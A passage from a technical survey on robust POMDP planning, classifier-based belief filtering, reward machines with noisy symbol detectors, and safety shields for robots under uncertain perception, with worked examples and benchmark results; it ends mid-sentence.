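### When the adversary chooses and what it sees

Bovy and colleagues distinguish a fixed worst case, in which the adversary chooses the probabilities once for the whole run, from a changing one, in which it may choose again at every step. In their delivery drone example, a dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, while wind makes the probability vary. They also allow cases in between, such as a city that moves its drone monitors around for a while before fixing their positions.

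In a fully observed problem with a rectangular set, the optimal value is the same whether the worst case is fixed or changing. The agent needs no memory, so the adversary gains nothing by changing its choice when a state recurs. Under partial observability the agent uses memory, and an adversary that has seen the same history can exploit it. In one small example, Bovy and colleagues calculate an optimal value of 66⅔ for a fixed worst case and 65½ for a changing one.

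The gap can be much larger. Suppose an installer may have crossed the detector's wires, so that its accuracy is either 90% or 10%. The robot can test the detector for free on a known wall. If the wiring is fixed, the robot can almost certainly identify it after a few dozen tests, then reverse the readings if necessary and earn nearly 2.25. If the wiring can change before every look, the tests don't help. An adversary can then cross the wires at random half the time, which makes the readings uninformative, and the robot can do no better than leave.

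The optimal value also depends on whether the adversary sees the agent's action before choosing. In another example from the paper, the value is 30 if it does and 150 if it doesn't. A simple game with a prize of 300 reproduces these numbers. One action wins the prize with probability $p$, the other wins it with probability $1-p$, and the adversary can set $p$ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If the adversary sees the action first, it can hold the chance of winning to 10%, which gives a value of 30. If it has to set $p$ first, the agent can pick an action by tossing a coin, which wins half the time whatever $p$ is and gives a value of 150.

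Bovy and colleagues found that published algorithms make different assumptions on these points, often implicitly. Of the six they classified, four assume a changing worst case and an adversary that sees the action, while two assume a fixed worst case and an adversary that moves first. Values from the two groups are therefore not directly comparable. For a detector, the right assumption depends on the cause of the uncertainty. A rate estimated from too few images is fixed but unknown, while errors caused by the weather can change during a run. A guarantee against a changing worst case also holds for a fixed one, since the adversary could always repeat its choice, but the guaranteed value may be lower than necessary.

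### How the algorithms work

The earliest robust methods extended value iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate of each belief's value. An ordinary POMDP has infinitely many beliefs, so the point-based version in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) updates the estimate only at selected beliefs. Osogami extended this approach to robust POMDPs in 2015. The robust update has the form

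$$V(b)=\max_a\;\min_{(T,O)\in\mathcal U}\Big[R(b,a)+\gamma\sum_z P(z\mid b,a)\,V(b')\Big]$$

where $R(b,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $b'$ is the next belief. For each selected belief and each action, the planner finds the model that makes the bracket smallest. It then keeps the action with the highest of these minimum values and repeats the process with the new estimates.

Both the probability of each reading and the next belief come from the adversary's model, so the calculation can follow a single belief. A robot in the field, however, does not know which model was used. *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (Nakao, Jiang and Shen, 2019) avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent learns the actual probabilities after each step. A corridor robot would then learn after each look how accurate that look had been,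 but few real detectors could provide this information.

Other methods avoid beliefs by searching for a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory states. The corridor plan is one example, with one memory state for "level" and one for "clear leads by one". Each new reading either switches the memory state or triggers the decision to enter or leave. A controller can be tested exactly because, combined with a model, it forms a Markov chain over pairs of hidden state and memory state, and robust value iteration on that chain finds the worst model in the set.

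Finding a good controller is harder. Suilen and colleagues (2020) and Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) treat it as an optimisation problem, with the number of memory states and the links between them fixed by the designer. The unknowns include the controller's action probabilities and the value of each pair of hidden state and memory state. Some of these unknowns are multiplied together, so the problem is not convex, and a solver can stop at a solution that is only locally best. The 2021 method uses sequential convex programming, which approximates the problem with a convex one near the current solution, solves that, and repeats from the new solution.

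*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) alternates between computing a controller for one ordinary POMDP from the set and finding the POMDP in the set that is worst for that controller, which is then used in the next round. In the corridor, starting from an accuracy of 90%, the first step gives the plan that waits for a lead of two. The worst accuracy for that plan is 75%, and the best policy at 75% is to leave at once. A robot that leaves at once does equally well at every accuracy, so the process stops at this policy, which is the robust one.

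Their algorithm, rFSCNet, carries out each round as follows:

1. It computes a quick approximate policy for the current POMDP. The usual choice, QMDP, assumes that the state will be fully known after one more step.
2. It simulates this policy 256 times for up to 200 steps and records the histories and actions.
3. It trains a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the history, to imitate the recorded actions.
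4. It groups the network's summaries into a small number of clusters, which become the controller's memory states.
5. It calculates the controller's worst-case cost over the whole uncertainty set.
6. It solves a linear programme to find a bad POMDP for this controller, with one fixed value for each uncertain probability, and starts the next round from there.

After at most 50 rounds, the algorithm returns the best controller it found. The evaluation in step 5 lets the adversary choose different probabilities for different memory states, so the calculated cost can be too high but not too low. The search is not guaranteed to improve the controller each round, because a newly trained network may be worse than the last one. Galesloot and colleagues chose imitation over policy gradients, which improve a policy by trial and error, because model-free gradient methods do not use the known model and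 need many more samples.

### Robust and nominal policies on four benchmarks

The paper tests rFSCNet on four simulated tasks with between 4,261 and 13,552 states. In Aircraft, a plane has to avoid an intruder. The pilot responds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the intruder changes direction with a probability in the same range. The other three tasks take place on grids, where each move has a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 of covering several cells instead of one. The agent has to keep away from patrols in Avoid, get past a faster opponent in Evade, and catch another robot before it escapes in Intercept. Each action adds a penalty of 1, and a crash or other bad outcome adds 100 more.

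The nominal policies come from the same kind of network, trained only on the POMDP in the middle of the uncertainty set. The table shows the median worst-case cost over 20 training runs, so lower is better. For the first two columns, a small second network compresses the summaries to turn the original network into a controller. The third column uses k-means instead, a standard clustering algorithm that gave the best results overall. The last column shows the lowest worst-case cost that an agent could achieve if it saw the full state.

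| Task | Nominal | Robust, same compression | Robust, k-means | Full state visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 105.91 | 102.95 | 103.30 | 94.24 |
| Avoid | 18.83 | 20.19 | 18.51 | 18.05 |
| Evade | 36.64 | 37.96 | 37.61 | 31.19 |
| Intercept | 110.47 | 79.71 | 56.20 | 16.99 |

With the same compression, robust training reduces the worst-case cost by 28% in Intercept and by 3% in Aircraft, but increases it by 7% in Avoid and 4% in Evade. Robust training optimises the worst case, so a perfectly optimised robust policy could not have a higher worst-case cost, and the increases must come from the approximations in training and compression. In Intercept, switching to k-means reduces the worst-case cost almost as much as switching from nominal to robust training. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that the task remains difficult because it rewards gathering information, which QMDP handles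 poorly.

They also trained networks on a model at either end of the intervals, and on random models from the set, a common practice in robotics called domain randomisation. These alternatives sometimes did well. In Avoid, training at the upper ends of the intervals slightly beat rFSCNet, but the other alternatives did very badly, and a designer would not have known in advance which one to choose.

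rFSCNet mostly does better than sequential convex programming. In Aircraft, the older method's worst-case cost was 116.03 with three memory states and 116.58 with nine, compared with 103.30 for rFSCNet with at most nine. An optimal controller should never do worse with more memory, but extra memory gives the solver more unknowns and perhaps more poor local solutions. The older method had the best result in Intercept, using three memory states. It was also faster in Aircraft, taking 19 minutes, while rFSCNet took almost three hours with its more computationally demanding settings.

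Galesloot and colleagues report only worst-case costs, so the results do not show how much the robust policies lose when the model is close to the middle of the set. The uncertainty comes from hand-chosen ranges for movement and pilot behaviour, and none of the four tasks includes the measured errors of an image classifier.

### What the equivalence with games settles

Researchers had long treated robust planning as a kind of game. Bovy and colleagues formally translated robust POMDPs into partially observable stochastic games, in which two players with limited information take turns. They used this translation to prove that an optimal robust policy always exists when the number of steps is limited. They left open whether the games have an equilibrium for discounted rewards over an unlimited number of steps.

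Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, proved that the translation also works in the other direction, from robust POMDPs to games. They add a turn for the adversary after each of the agent's actions. The adversary's possible moves are the corners of the uncertainty set for that state and action, and it can reach any other point in the set by choosing among the corners at random. If a detector's accuracy is between 75% and 90%, the corners are 75% and 90%, and choosing the 90% corner two-thirds of the time gives an accuracy of 85%. The reverse translation shows that robust POMDPs are as hard as these games, so known limits on solving the games also apply to robust planning.

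An algorithm can decide whether a robust POMDP has a policy that is certain never to reach a bad state, though the time it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the model. But no algorithm can decide, for every robust POMDP, whether some policy avoids bad states forever with a probability of at least, for example, 99%.

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) extends the equivalence to rewards. With a limited number of steps, an algorithm can decide whether a policy guarantees a given total reward, but the problem is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely. Over an unlimited run, the question is undecidable for both total and average reward. An algorithm can approximate discounted values to any precision. The same results hold for CVaR, the average over the worst runs.

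Some of this difficulty is already present in ordinary POMDPs. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, notes that an ordinary POMDP is a robust POMDP whose uncertainty set contains one model, so the robust problem is at least as hard. Many individual problems, such as the corridor, are still solvable despite these results. The results explain why practical methods use small controllers, limited horizons or approximate values. Both papers assume a rectangular set and a changing worst case, so they do not directly cover a detector whose accuracy is fixed but unknown.

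### The price of robustness

The usual objection to robust planning is that it is too cautious. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not respond to the drone's policy, so it makes little sense to plan as if it would always blow in the most harmful way. The corridor robot likewise gives up all its possible earnings because the detector might be at the bottom of its range.

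A smaller uncertainty set reduces this loss. With 180 correct readings out of 200, the confidence interval from the first section runs from about 85% to 94%. The robust plan for that range waits for a lead of three and guarantees 1.55. If the true accuracy is 90%, it earns only 0.09 less than the best plan. An adversary that can change the accuracy between looks cannot lower the guarantee, because lower accuracy hurts this plan at every stage. However, a 95% confidence interval can miss the true accuracy, and then the guarantee does not hold.

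The designer can also start from a plan and ask how much error it tolerates. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies this question. Waiting for a lead of three instead of two lowers the corridor plan's break-even accuracy from about 81% to about 77%.

If the data cannot rule out 75%, the designer can still use information about how likely each accuracy is. In the simplest case, the accuracy is equally likely to be 75% or 90% and stays the same throughout. The table compares three plans. The last column is for a designer who knows only that the accuracy is between 75% and 90% and averages 85% across the detectors in use.

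| Plan | Value at 75% | Value at 90% | Average at even odds | Guaranteed average if the mean is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a lead of two | −2.23 | 2.25 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Wait for a lead of three | −0.48 | 2.16 | 0.84 | 1.28 |

At even odds, the nominal plan is worth about 0.01, hardly better than leaving. Waiting for one more "clear" reading raises the average to 0.84, and this plan beats leaving as long as the chance of a 75% detector is below about 82%. Averaging over the models can therefore lead to a plan that neither the nominal nor the robust planner would choose.

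A Bayes-adaptive planner treats the unknown accuracy as another hidden part of the state. It learns the error rates from the readings, like the Bayesian filter in the first section, and accounts for that learning when it plans. A "clear" reading followed by a "blocked" one leaves the probability of an obstacle at 50% but raises the probability that the detector is the worse one from 50% to 68%. The best plan becomes slightly stricter as the readings disagree and is worth 0.85, barely more than the simple rule. The approach depends on the prior probabilities, so if the designer wrongly gives the worse detector a low prior, the planner will again rely on a bad model.

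Distributionally robust planning gives a weaker guarantee. It assumes that the probabilities come from an unknown distribution, and it guards against the worst distribution that fits what the designer knows. Nakao and colleagues describe this knowledge by moments, such as the mean. In the corridor, the worst distribution with a mean of 85% makes a third of the detectors 75% accurate and the rest 90% accurate. Waiting for a lead of three then earns 1.28 on average, and it earns at least as much under any other distribution with the same mean. Knowing the mean is therefore enough to make looking worthwhile, even though the range still includes 75%.

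Saghafian's ambiguous POMDPs are another compromise, in which each policy's score is a weighted average of its worst and best values over the set. For the two plans that look, these values occur at 75% and 90%, so equal weights give the same scores as even odds. The designer has to choose the weight based on how cautious they want to be, because test data cannot determine it.

Abate and colleagues keep the full worst-case guarantee and improve only the choice between policies that tie in the worst case. In their example, an agent can try to reach a rewarding state with one action that succeeds with probability $\xi$ or another that succeeds with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Neither action succeeds if $\xi$ is 0, so every policy has the same worst-case value, and an ordinary robust planner may pick the weaker action. A best-effort policy picks the stronger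 one, which is better for every $\xi$ above 0. Abate and colleagues prove that the fully observed problems they study always have a policy that is both optimal in the worst case and best-effort, and their algorithm finds one with little extra computation. Tie-breaking does not help the corridor robot, because with a range of 75% to 90%, every plan in which it looks has a worst-case value below 0.

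### Errors outside the set

The guarantee covers only the models in the set. Suppose the designer uses the interval from 85% to 94% and the robust plan that waits for a lead of three. The detector is 90% accurate on single images, but every later look repeats the first result. Half the time the robot reads "clear" three times and enters, and one in ten of those corridors is blocked. The plan earns $4.5-5-2=-2.5$ on average, below the guaranteed minimum of 1.55.

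Letting the worst case change between looks does not help here, because the accuracy still stays between 85% and 94% at every look. To cover a detector that repeats itself, the set would have to allow every accuracy from 0% to 100%, and the robot would then have no reason to look. Even if each look copies the last one only half the time, the accuracy after a wrong reading is 45%, and leaving is also the robust choice under a set that includes this figure. The designer can avoid such a wide set by adding the cause of the repetition to the state, as in the four-state corridor, and then putting a range on how often the detector is fooled.

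A set of sensor models also doesn't protect against errors in the rewards. In the building where 30% of the clear corridors are icy, the plan that waits for a lead of three loses 1.84 per corridor, even with independent looks and a 90% accurate detector. To cover this case, the uncertainty set must also include a range for the share of icy floors.

Robust models can still contain false zeros. In the interval models that Galesloot and colleagues use, each transition is either impossible or has an interval with a lower bound above zero. If a designer copies the zero from the TaxiNet table into such a model, the adversary can never give label 2 to an image from class 1. To allow for that error, the designer has to give it a small positive probability before planning starts.

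## Simulation experiments with image classifiers and noisy symbols

Simulations that include an image classifier test perception and planning together, and they can measure how much reward a policy loses to imperfect vision.

### From a classifier's output to a belief

Nobody can write down the probability of every possible photograph in each state. A confusion matrix avoids the problem by reducing each image to a label, but that throws away the network's confidence. The method of Schäfers and colleagues, Perception-Based Beliefs, keeps it. The method starts from the probability $f(s \mid z)$ that the network assigns to state $s$ after seeing image $z$, and turns it around:

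$$O(z \mid s) = \frac{f(s \mid z)\,\Pr(z)}{\Pr(s)}$$

The factor $\Pr(z)$ is the same for every state, so it cancels when the filter makes the probabilities add up to one. If every state is equally common, $\Pr(s)$ cancels too, and the update becomes

$$b'(s') = \frac{f(s' \mid z)\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} f(s'' \mid z)\,\sum_s T(s'' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

The filter multiplies the predicted belief by the network's output. If there are other sensors, such as a microphone for detecting a siren, it also multiplies by their observation probabilities.

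Schäfers and colleagues prove that this update gives the same belief as Bayes' rule if the classifier is exact. An exact classifier can be unsure about a blurred picture, but its probabilities must be correct, so that the corridor is clear in 70% of the pictures to which it gives a 70% chance of "clear". The theorem does not bound the error for a nearly exact classifier. The proof also assumes that all states are equally common, and this assumption matters even when the classifier is exact.

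### Counting the class frequencies twice

A classifier's output reflects how common each class was in its training images. Suppose a network learns to recognise blocked corridors from a collection in which clear ones outnumber blocked ones by 9 to 1. It is then given an image that a blocked corridor is three times as likely to produce as a clear one. For a corridor drawn from the training collection, the correct odds are $9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 3$ to 1 in favour of "clear", so a well-calibrated network outputs 75% clear.

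If the robot's belief that the corridor is clear was 50% before the picture, the simplified update raises it to 75%. The picture was evidence for "blocked", so the belief should fall to 25%. A second picture of the same strength raises the belief to 90%, when it should be 10%. This error occurs because the filter already has its own estimate of how likely a clear corridor is, and the simplified update multiplies in the training frequencies again with each picture.

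With the 90% detector, this makes the robot lose about 50.6 per corridor on average under the original corridor plan. A "blocked" picture gives odds of 9 to 1 for "blocked", but the training frequencies cancel these exactly, so the belief that the corridor is clear stays at 50% and the robot looks again. A "clear" picture raises the belief to 98.8%, and the robot enters. The robot therefore never leaves, but keeps looking until it gets one "clear" picture and then enters, even if the corridor is blocked.

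The remedy is to keep the divisor $\Pr(s)$ and set it to the class frequencies in the training data, or to train on equal numbers of images from each class. Calibration does not help, because the network in this example is already calibrated for its training data. Schäfers and colleagues calibrate by dividing the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. For one of their classifiers the best constant was 1.222, which would reduce odds of 9 to 1 to about 6 to 1. This changes how strongly the network favours its preferred class but does not remove the influence of the training frequencies.

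It is hard to tell how much this affected their own experiments. They rendered one of the three image sets to cover every combination of state and action, so its classes should be about equally common. The other two sets are public photo collections, whose classes may not be equally common.

### Three simulated tasks

In Intersection, a car approaches a junction and must judge the colour of a traffic light from photographs and the presence of an ambulance from an unreliable siren detector. The penalty is 100 for crossing on red, a further 200 for crossing in front of the ambulance, and 1 for each step of waiting. In FlowerGrid, a robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, each with its own species of flower, and must infer its position from photographs of the flowers. It receives a reward of 10 for picking the right flower and 100 for then reaching the goal, while picking a poisonous flower brings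 a penalty of 10 and ends the run. FrozenLake is a standard test problem in which the agent must cross ice without falling into a hole. Here it must infer its position from an image.

Schäfers and colleagues divide each image collection into three parts, one to train the classifier, one for planning and one to test the finished policy. The planner simulates the robot's observations by drawing pictures from the second part and running them through the classifier, as the robot will later have to do. Using the pictures' known labels instead would amount to assuming that one look always reveals the correct label.

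Most methods in the table use the same planner, HSVI, which improves upper and lower bounds on the value of selected beliefs. The oracle receives the visual part of the state, such as the colour of the light, as input. "Current prediction only" uses the network's output for the latest image as the belief, ignoring earlier images. DQN is a deep reinforcement learning method that learns to act directly from images. The figures are average discounted rewards over 1,000 runs.

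| Method | Intersection | FlowerGrid | FrozenLake 4×4 | FrozenLake 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | −3.32 | 57.8 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Perception-based beliefs | −3.57 | 56.6 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| The same, with a threshold | −4.47 | 52.3 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| The same, with weighting | −4.11 | 56.5 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Current prediction only | −3.41 | 45.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| DQN | −6.35 | 34.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
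| Images ignored | −15.4 | 24.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

FlowerGrid gives the clearest evidence for the filter. The gap between perfect vision and no vision is 33.5 points there, and the filter recovers 96% of it, while the current prediction alone recovers 62%. The flower classifier is the least accurate of the three, but the filter can correct many of its mistakes using a rough estimate of where the robot was one step earlier. For example, the belief changes little when a photograph resembles a flower from the far corner of the grid.

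In the other tasks, memory adds no measurable benefit because the classifier is almost always right, which leaves the filter few errors to correct. Using only the current prediction works slightly better than filtering in Intersection, and nearly every method matches the oracle in FrozenLake.

As in the corridor, average rewards can hide the risk. In Intersection, the version with a threshold averages 0.9 less reward than the version without one. This difference could come either from waiting one extra step per run or from crossing on red about once more in every hundred runs.

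Schäfers and colleagues also combined their filter with POMCP, a planner that represents its belief with sampled states and chooses actions by simulating many possible futures. The combination earned only 30.8 in FlowerGrid and −15.7 in Intersection, no better than ignoring the images, though these figures come from ten runs. Its belief stayed close to the correct one when the images were clean, so they blame an inefficient implementation of the planner, which would keep it from searching far enough to make good use of that belief.

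These tasks are small. Intersection has 42 combinations of light, position and siren, FlowerGrid has 50 states, and the larger lake has 128. The filter has to multiply by one number per state, and the classifier needs training images for every visual state. Neither is difficult at this size, but the results do not show that the method would work for a street scene with a dozen moving objects.

### Corrupted images and overconfident errors

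To test robustness, Schäfers and colleagues added random black and white pixels to some of the images. One kind of corruption reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 40%, and the other replaced the whole image with noise. As the share of corrupted images rose, the filter's performance fell more slowly than the other methods' did. Until almost every image was corrupted, the filter did better in most tasks than the planner that ignores images. The methods without a filter sometimes did significantly worse than that planner.

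They also tried two ways to reduce a picture's influence on the belief when the network is uncertain. The first ignores the picture if the network's uncertainty score exceeds a threshold, and updates the belief from the transitions and other sensors alone. The second averages the network's output with a uniform distribution, giving the uniform distribution more weight as the score rises, and ignores the picture once the score reaches 0.5. They compared three uncertainty scores: one minus the highest class probability; the entropy of the output, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes; and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

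All of these scores fail if the network is confidently wrong. Suppose the car's belief is 80% "red" and 20% "green" when a corrupted photograph arrives, and the network assigns 99% to "green". The first score is 0.01, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so the filter accepts the picture and the belief jumps to 96% "green". If the network had assigned 60% to "green", the score would have been 0.4, and the filter would have ignored the picture and kept its belief of 80% "red". The traffic-light network often made confident errors on noisy pictures, and all versions of the filter lost more reward in Intersection than in the other tasks. Lower thresholds still helped there when many images were corrupted, because the filter then rejected the pictures on which the network was wrong but uncertain.

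In FlowerGrid, lower thresholds made the results worse, and the best version had no threshold. Schäfers and colleagues suggest that the flower network usually split its probability among only a few of the 25 species. If it gives one species 60% and another 40%, that rules out 23 cells, but a threshold of 0.1 discards the picture. The weighted version would keep most of this information, giving the two species 37.6% and 25.6% and the others 1.6% each. This version did well in both tasks without tuning, so it is the safer default, although the plain filter was better in Intersection when the images were clean.

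The choice of score also mattered. The highest class probability did slightly better than the alternatives in FlowerGrid but significantly worse in Intersection. A designer would therefore have to test the score and threshold on the kind of corruption the robot will encounter, but may not know what kind that is.

The corruption tests are also easier than real deployment in two ways. First, the planning images were corrupted at the same rate as the test images, so the planner had data on how the classifier performed on corrupted images, even though the classifier was trained on clean ones. It would have no such data for a camera that gets dirty after deployment. Second, the simulator draws a new photograph at random for each observation, so a robot that stays beside a misclassified flower soon gets a picture of a different specimen. A real camera would keep returning nearly the same image,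 and the classifier could repeat the mistake.

### Tasks defined by symbols

Many tasks depend on what has already happened, not only on where the robot is now. A robot told to fetch coffee and take it to the office should go to the coffee machine first, but its position does not show whether it has already been there. A reward machine records this progress. It is an automaton, a small diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a condition such as "coffee" or "office". When the condition holds, the machine moves to the next state and may give a reward. In the coffee task, it goes from "start" to "has coffee" and then to "finished".

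If the detector that recognises the symbols makes mistakes, the robot can't reliably track its progress through the task. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) showed that the problem is then a POMDP whose hidden state includes the reward machine's state, and compared three ways to estimate progress.

The simplest approach is to trust every label. In one example, a mining robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. One nearby cell contains pyrite, but the robot gives it a 60% chance of containing gold. A robot that trusts its best guess digs there, records "gold" as a fact and goes to the depot with nothing.

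The second way keeps a belief over the machine's states and updates it as if the errors were independent. If the robot digs in a cell that it believes has a 30% chance of containing gold, its belief that it has gold becomes 30%. Digging there again raises the belief to 51%, and after $k$ attempts it is $1-0.7^k$. The true chance stays at 30%, because the cell either contains gold or does not. The trained robot dug in the same cell repeatedly to raise its belief.

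This is the repeated-evidence error from the corridor, but the update also has a flaw that remains even with an ideal detector. Li and colleagues describe a world that is permanently in one of two states, where the machine advances only in the first. The first observation is uninformative, so the belief that the machine has advanced is correctly 50%. The next observation shows that the world is in the second state, so the machine cannot have advanced. But the update can only move probability along the machine's transitions, and none lead back, so the belief stays at 50% or above. A correct filter would track the world and the machine together, so it could use later observations to correct earlier estimates.

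The third method is to train a recurrent network to predict the machine's state directly from the history. The network can learn that a second dig in the same cell changes nothing. With an ideal network, this method gives the correct belief in every POMDP, which neither of the other two can do.

Li and colleagues tested the methods in the mine and in three larger simulations, using reinforcement learning to train the policies. The method that predicted progress directly earned nearly as much reward as an oracle given the true symbols, while a recurrent policy that did not use the reward machine made little progress. The other two methods did well in some tasks and failed badly in others. In one task, a vehicle with only a forward-facing camera had to pass a traffic light, collect a package and return. The method that treated its predicted labels as correct often reversed the vehicle through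 the red light without being able to see the light's colour, even though training used the true rewards, including a delayed penalty for running the light.

In another task, a cleaning robot had to make sure that three kitchen chores were done, and each had a one-in-three chance of being done already. The version that assumed independent errors often waited in the foyer until it believed the kitchen was clean. If it treated each step in the foyer as a new one-in-three chance that each chore was done, ten steps would raise its belief that all three were done to 95%, when the true probability is 1 in 27.

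The best method also needs the most information. Its network learns from histories labelled with the machine's true state, which requires knowing exactly what happened in thousands of training runs, and each new task needs a new network. The two weaker methods, which handle repeated errors worse, only need a detector for the individual symbols. In one test GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had no training on the task but recognised the symbols nearly as well as a custom network.

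### Learning the task from noisy labels

So far the robot has been given the reward machine. Prob-IRM, a method from Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learns the machine from noisy labels while it learns how to act. It works in four steps:

1. It uses Bayes' rule to turn each detector reading into a probability that the symbol was really present.
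2. It draws ten definite histories from each noisy one, by deciding at random, with those probabilities, which symbols occurred.
3. A logic-based learning program searches for a small machine that agrees with most of these histories. A history that disagrees adds a penalty but does not rule the machine out.
4. A neural network learns a policy from the robot's observations and its belief about the machine's state. If that belief disagrees too much with how the runs actually end, the program learns a new machine.

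The last step assumes that the robot always knows whether a run has succeeded, failed or not finished, however noisy the symbols are.

The main tests introduced errors only in the first symbol or symbols a task required, at "sensor confidence" levels of 100%, 90% and 80%. Confidence here means the chance that a detected symbol is really there, not the detector's accuracy. In an office of 108 cells with two coffee machines, a detector has to be right about 99.5% of the time for its "coffee" readings to be 80% reliable, because it can raise a false alarm in any of the many cells without a machine. The 80% setting may therefore involve a fairly accurate detector, although it would still raise two or three false alarms in a run of 500 steps.

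At all three levels, Prob-IRM did about as well as a policy with a correct hand-written machine on two office tasks, fetching coffee and fetching coffee and mail, though it took longer to learn. On a third, visiting four places in order, it succeeded at the 100% and 90% levels but did worse at 80%. It also solved three tasks in a continuous world of moving balls. An earlier method that treats labels as certain generally did well without noise but much worse with it. But in the hardest ball task it failed even with perfect labels, apparently because it ran out of computing time, so its failure there is little evidence about the effect of noise.

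Prob-IRM's belief update also assumes independent errors. Parac and colleagues give an example in which the robot stays in one cell and gets the same "coffee" reading three times, so its belief that it has coffee rises to 65%, then 88%, then 96%. Even if the errors were independent, the update would give too little weight to a contradictory reading. If the second reading were "no coffee", the two readings would cancel and the belief should return to about 2%, but it would stay at 65% because this machine cannot move backwards either.

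Parac and colleagues report that the repeated-label problem had little practical effect in their experiments. A related build-up did matter when they added noise to all three symbols in the coffee task. The hand-written machine can go directly from "start" to "finished" if the coffee and office symbols appear together. At each step there was a small chance that both were present, so the false belief that the task was finished grew over time and could end a run early. The learned machine accumulated this belief more slowly and did better than the correct, hand-written one.

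At 80% confidence, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three places in order, but it did worse with four and much worse with five. If each detection is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, three detections are all correct 51% of the time, but five are all correct only 33% of the time. As tasks get longer, Prob-IRM therefore has to learn a larger machine from fewer error-free examples of success.

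In most of these experiments the detectors are artificial, with error rates that the experimenter sets and gives to the robot. Parac and colleagues ran one test on the coffee task with trained linear classifiers instead. The classifiers' average F1 scores, which are 1 for a perfect detector and fall with both misses and false alarms, ranged from 0.59 for the symbol the robot had to avoid to 0.95 for mail. The policy with the hand-written machine, which describes the task correctly, still did not solve the task reliably with these detectors. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than that policy, and both fell short of the best possible performance.

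## Shields that block actions when perception is uncertain

The policies in those simulations choose actions for their expected reward, so a wrong estimate of the state can lead them to choose dangerous actions. A shield is a separate check at run time that blocks any action whose estimated safety falls below a set level. The designer can attach one to any policy, including a neural network that is too complex to analyse.

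### When the robot can see the state

Shields were first developed for agents that know their state. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed them for reinforcement learning. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler and colleagues, 2022) credits Jansen and colleagues with the first method for computing shields in a Markov decision process using a limited lookahead.

For each state and action, a program calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most $\epsilon$. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, proved that an agent restricted to allowed actions reaches an unsafe state within $N$ steps with probability at most

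$$1-(1-\epsilon)^N$$

This has the same form as the earlier bound on the failure probability, so it also weakens as runs get longer. The theorem requires the agent to start in a safe state and always have an allowed action.

The second condition can fail. Suppose a one-way passage ends in a drop, and the shield's lookahead is too short to reach it from the entrance. The shield lets the robot in, and a few steps later every action leads to the drop, so the shield blocks them all and the robot is stuck. Some earlier shields avoid this by comparing each action only with the safest one in the same state. This always leaves the agent an allowed action, but the bound no longer holds, because even the safest action may be deadly.

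In the corridor from the first section, a shield that had access to the true state would allow "enter" if the corridor were clear and block it otherwise. But the robot has only its readings, and a shield that relied only on the latest label would allow "enter" every time the corridor was wrongly labeled "clear".

### Keeping every possible state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) presents a shield that tracks the belief support, the set of states the robot could be in, without using probabilities. After each action and reading, the shield updates this set to the states that the robot could have reached from the old set and that could have produced the reading.

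A support is winning if some policy starting from it is certain to avoid all bad states and, where the task has a goal, to reach the goal eventually. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow is winning. Checking only supports is sound because a policy that must never enter a bad state has to be safe from every state in the support, whether the belief gives that state 49% or 0.01%. The shield therefore needs a correct list of possible transitions, but not their probabilities. If the task is only to avoid bad states, the list may include transitions that never happen, as long as it also includes all those that do.

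Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks with several reinforcement learning methods. With REINFORCE, unshielded agents broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes on average, while shielded agents never did. The shield also sped up learning in most tasks. In Obstacle, where a robot must cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is, an unshielded random policy crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. The shield used the correct transitions of the simulated world, so the absence of violations confirms the theorem but does not show what happens when the list of transitions is wrong.

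Support-based shields can also work with planners that look ahead. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) added them to POMCP, and the versions that split the model into parts scaled to millions of states.

An image classifier that can produce any label in any state causes a different problem, because its readings never remove a state from the support. The corridor robot could read "clear" a hundred times in a row, and the shield would still forbid it to enter because "blocked" would remain possible. Wrongly treating a label as impossible in some state is worse. If the true probability is above the zero listed in the TaxiNet table from the first section, and the designer copies that zero into the model, a single image mislabelled in this way removes the true state from the support. The shield may then allow an unsafe action.

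### From labelled images to a set of beliefs

Scarbro and Mangal's interval shield keeps the probabilities but allows for errors in them. It starts with a Clopper–Pearson interval for each entry of the confusion matrix. If a label appears $k$ times in $n$ images of a class, the ends of the interval, $p^-$ and $p^+$, are the rates at which a count this extreme would be just barely plausible:

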